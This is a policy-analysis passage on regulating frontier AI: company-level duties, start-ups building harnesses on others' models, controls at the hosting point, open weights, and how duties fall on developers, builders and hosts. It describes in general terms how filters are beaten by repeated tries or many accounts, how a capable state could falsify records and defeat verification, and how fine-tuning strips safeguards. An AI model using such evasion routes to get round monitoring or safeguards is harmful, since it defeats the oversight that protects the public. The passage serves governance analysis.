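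A rule that applies to companies also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers report at regular intervals on major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any of their models or systems. Developers would also report big decisions made between those reports, such as training a model, updating one or connecting an old one to new tools. A much better harness would probably belong in such a report, but it might go unreported under a rule triggered by new models.

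Another argument is that a law covering only models with proven dangerous abilities would give companies a reason not to look for those abilities. A law that applied to a company whatever it found would remove that reason.

They think rules about uses have a different weakness. HB 1709, a bill that Texas considered until March 2025, would have required many businesses that used AI to produce risk plans and impact assessments. They think an employer might have needed both just for asking a language model to help write a job advertisement. That is a fair criticism of a broadly worded bill, but not of a narrow rule for, say, software that rejects applicants.

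A spending limit is also only a rough measure of danger. A company can spend $1 billion on mediocre models, and a better company can get the same result for less. But company budgets are easier to track than training methods. A developer might try to avoid the limit by splitting $1.2 billion of spending among three subsidiaries, but courts and regulators can already count companies under common control as one, and very few companies are large enough for this to be worth trying.

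Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what the companies covered by regulation should have to do, describing a range from simple disclosure to inspections like those at nuclear power stations. By August 2026, three US states had laws about the safety frameworks of leading developers, according to ARI (2026), an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the group complains that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be good enough for the risks. Without such a requirement, a company can comply by publishing a weak plan and following it.

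The US executive branch has also been considering a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules would legally bind every leading AI developer. Lawfare discusses how to design one so that the companies it regulates don't end up controlling it. Such a body could revise its rules for harnesses faster than a legislature, but its members would have an interest in keeping them light.

### Small firms that build on large firms' models

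The most serious objection to company-based rules is that a small firm can build a powerful system on someone else's model. A start-up that spends $5 million on a hacking agent reaches only 0.5% of the sample law's limit. The start-up doesn't need to train anything, and automated search can now improve a harness in a day or two.

Caputo (2025) raised a related worry that focusing rules on a few large companies makes less sense if progress no longer depends on enormous training runs. Those companies still matter a great deal, but new abilities now also appear elsewhere.

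The seriousness of the objection depends on where the start-up gets its model. If it uses a large developer's API, every call goes through a company that the law does cover. The developer can require the start-up to identify itself, watch for signs of hacking and cut off its access. The rule then applies to the start-up indirectly, though less effectively if the start-up divides its calls among several developers.

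If the start-up downloads the weights and runs them on its own computers, no large company is involved after the download. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities might spread to many firms behind the leaders, and admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate those firms. They argue that rules for the largest developers would still be necessary because the newest dangers would appear at those developers first. That seems right, but it is a reason to use company rules alongside other rules, not instead of them.

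Regulating every small builder directly would be expensive and would mostly affect harmless products. Ansari cites work by Williams and colleagues that recommends starting with voluntary guidance and duties for the original developers, and only later regulating the firms that adapt models. A narrower option would be to cover firms of any size that offer systems for especially dangerous work, such as automated hacking, just as safety rules cover even small laboratories that keep dangerous viruses.

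### Controls at the point of use

Every request to a model passes through its host, however small the customer. Ansari reviewed twenty controls that could apply where models are hosted. Some monitor how people use a model, others verify facts such as which model a host is actually running, and the rest enforce limits.

He rated fifteen of the twenty controls as deployable now, meaning that at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. A control with this rating may still not satisfy a regulator or stop a determined opponent. For example, a company may keep detailed records for billing but have no way to prove to an inspector that they are complete.

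Ansari then considered opponents at three levels of capability and in four roles: the model's developer, the firm that deploys it, the end user, and someone who fine-tunes the model or builds a harness for it. The good ratings hold only if the deploying firm cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. He rated none of the twenty controls adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Such a state could falsify the records, misreport which model it is using and defeat the verification software.

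A hypothetical example shows what these controls can do in easier cases. Suppose each harmful request has an independent 1% chance of getting past a filter. Someone who can try 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success. If the host closes an account after five blocked requests, the chance falls to about 5%. But someone with 20 accounts gets 100 tries again, and the chance returns to 63%. The filter, the account limit and the identity check are each much weaker without the others, and only the host can combine them.

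Narayanan and Kapoor also propose that anyone who hosts a model, whether or not its weights are public, should have to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They argue that it is easier to recognise misuse afterwards, from hundreds of requests by one account, than to judge each request as it arrives. Such monitoring reduces users' privacy because it means examining what they ask, which is much more personal than records of training runs.

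Ansari's ratings are one researcher's judgement, based on evidence from four vendors. A second rater independently scored seven of the twenty controls and agreed on five. Their agreement was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In both disagreements, the second rater was one step more cautious. If that pattern held for all twenty controls, about six ratings would get worse, so the count of fifteen could well be too high. The verdict on powerful states is less likely to change, because more cautious ratings would only strengthen it.

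### Weights that anyone can download

The ratings also depend on a commercial provider hosting the model. Ansari treats copies on private computers as a limit on his review's scope. Platform controls don't work on those copies, and fine-tuning can also remove the safeguards inside the model.

The talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* describes the same problems but also presents open weights as highly valuable, because they spread power more widely and make a lot of safety research possible.

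If Anthropic published the weights behind Fable and Mythos, the distinction between the two would largely disappear. Anyone could build the version with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic couldn't close an account or correct a filter. A developer that publishes its weights should therefore test the model as if every user had the least restricted version.

Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* discusses a tiered approach, in which more capable models would have to meet stricter conditions before release. This makes particular sense for open weights, because publication can't be reversed.

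### Which duties fit which unit

The developer of a model should test what the weights can do, protect them from theft and decide whether to publish them. These duties belong at the level of the model because every system built on it uses the same weights, and nobody downstream can retrain them or take back a published copy.

The firm that builds an agent should control what the agent can access and do. It can require a person to approve payments, keep the agent out of files it doesn't need, record its actions and provide a way to stop it. The organisation that uses the agent should then test it in its own setting, as the vending machine shows, and supervise it. Neither should have to guarantee the underlying model, but both should have a right to the model developer's test results, even when the seller has tried to exclude their kind of use.

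Hosts are best placed to check identities, track accounts over time and limit how many agents one customer can run. These checks should be strictest for the least restricted versions of a model. For ordinary requests, the loss of privacy would probably outweigh the benefit.

Large developers should have company-wide duties covering security, the agents they use internally, and regular reports on what their models and systems can do together. Small firms shouldn't have to do all of this, but a firm of any size that offers systems for hacking or dangerous biology should have to assess them, no matter who trained the model.

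The amended EU rule makes the original provider help a firm that changes the purpose of the provider's system, but a developer also needs to know when someone else's harness gets far more out of its model than its own tests did. Builders that sell such systems could have a duty to tell the developer, which would then have to test again.

None of these duties applies to a skilled group that downloads a model, builds a harness in private and never sells it. The last effective controls on such a group are the developer's decision whether to publish the weights and ordinary defences such as software updates and email scanners, which work even if nobody knows what the group has built.
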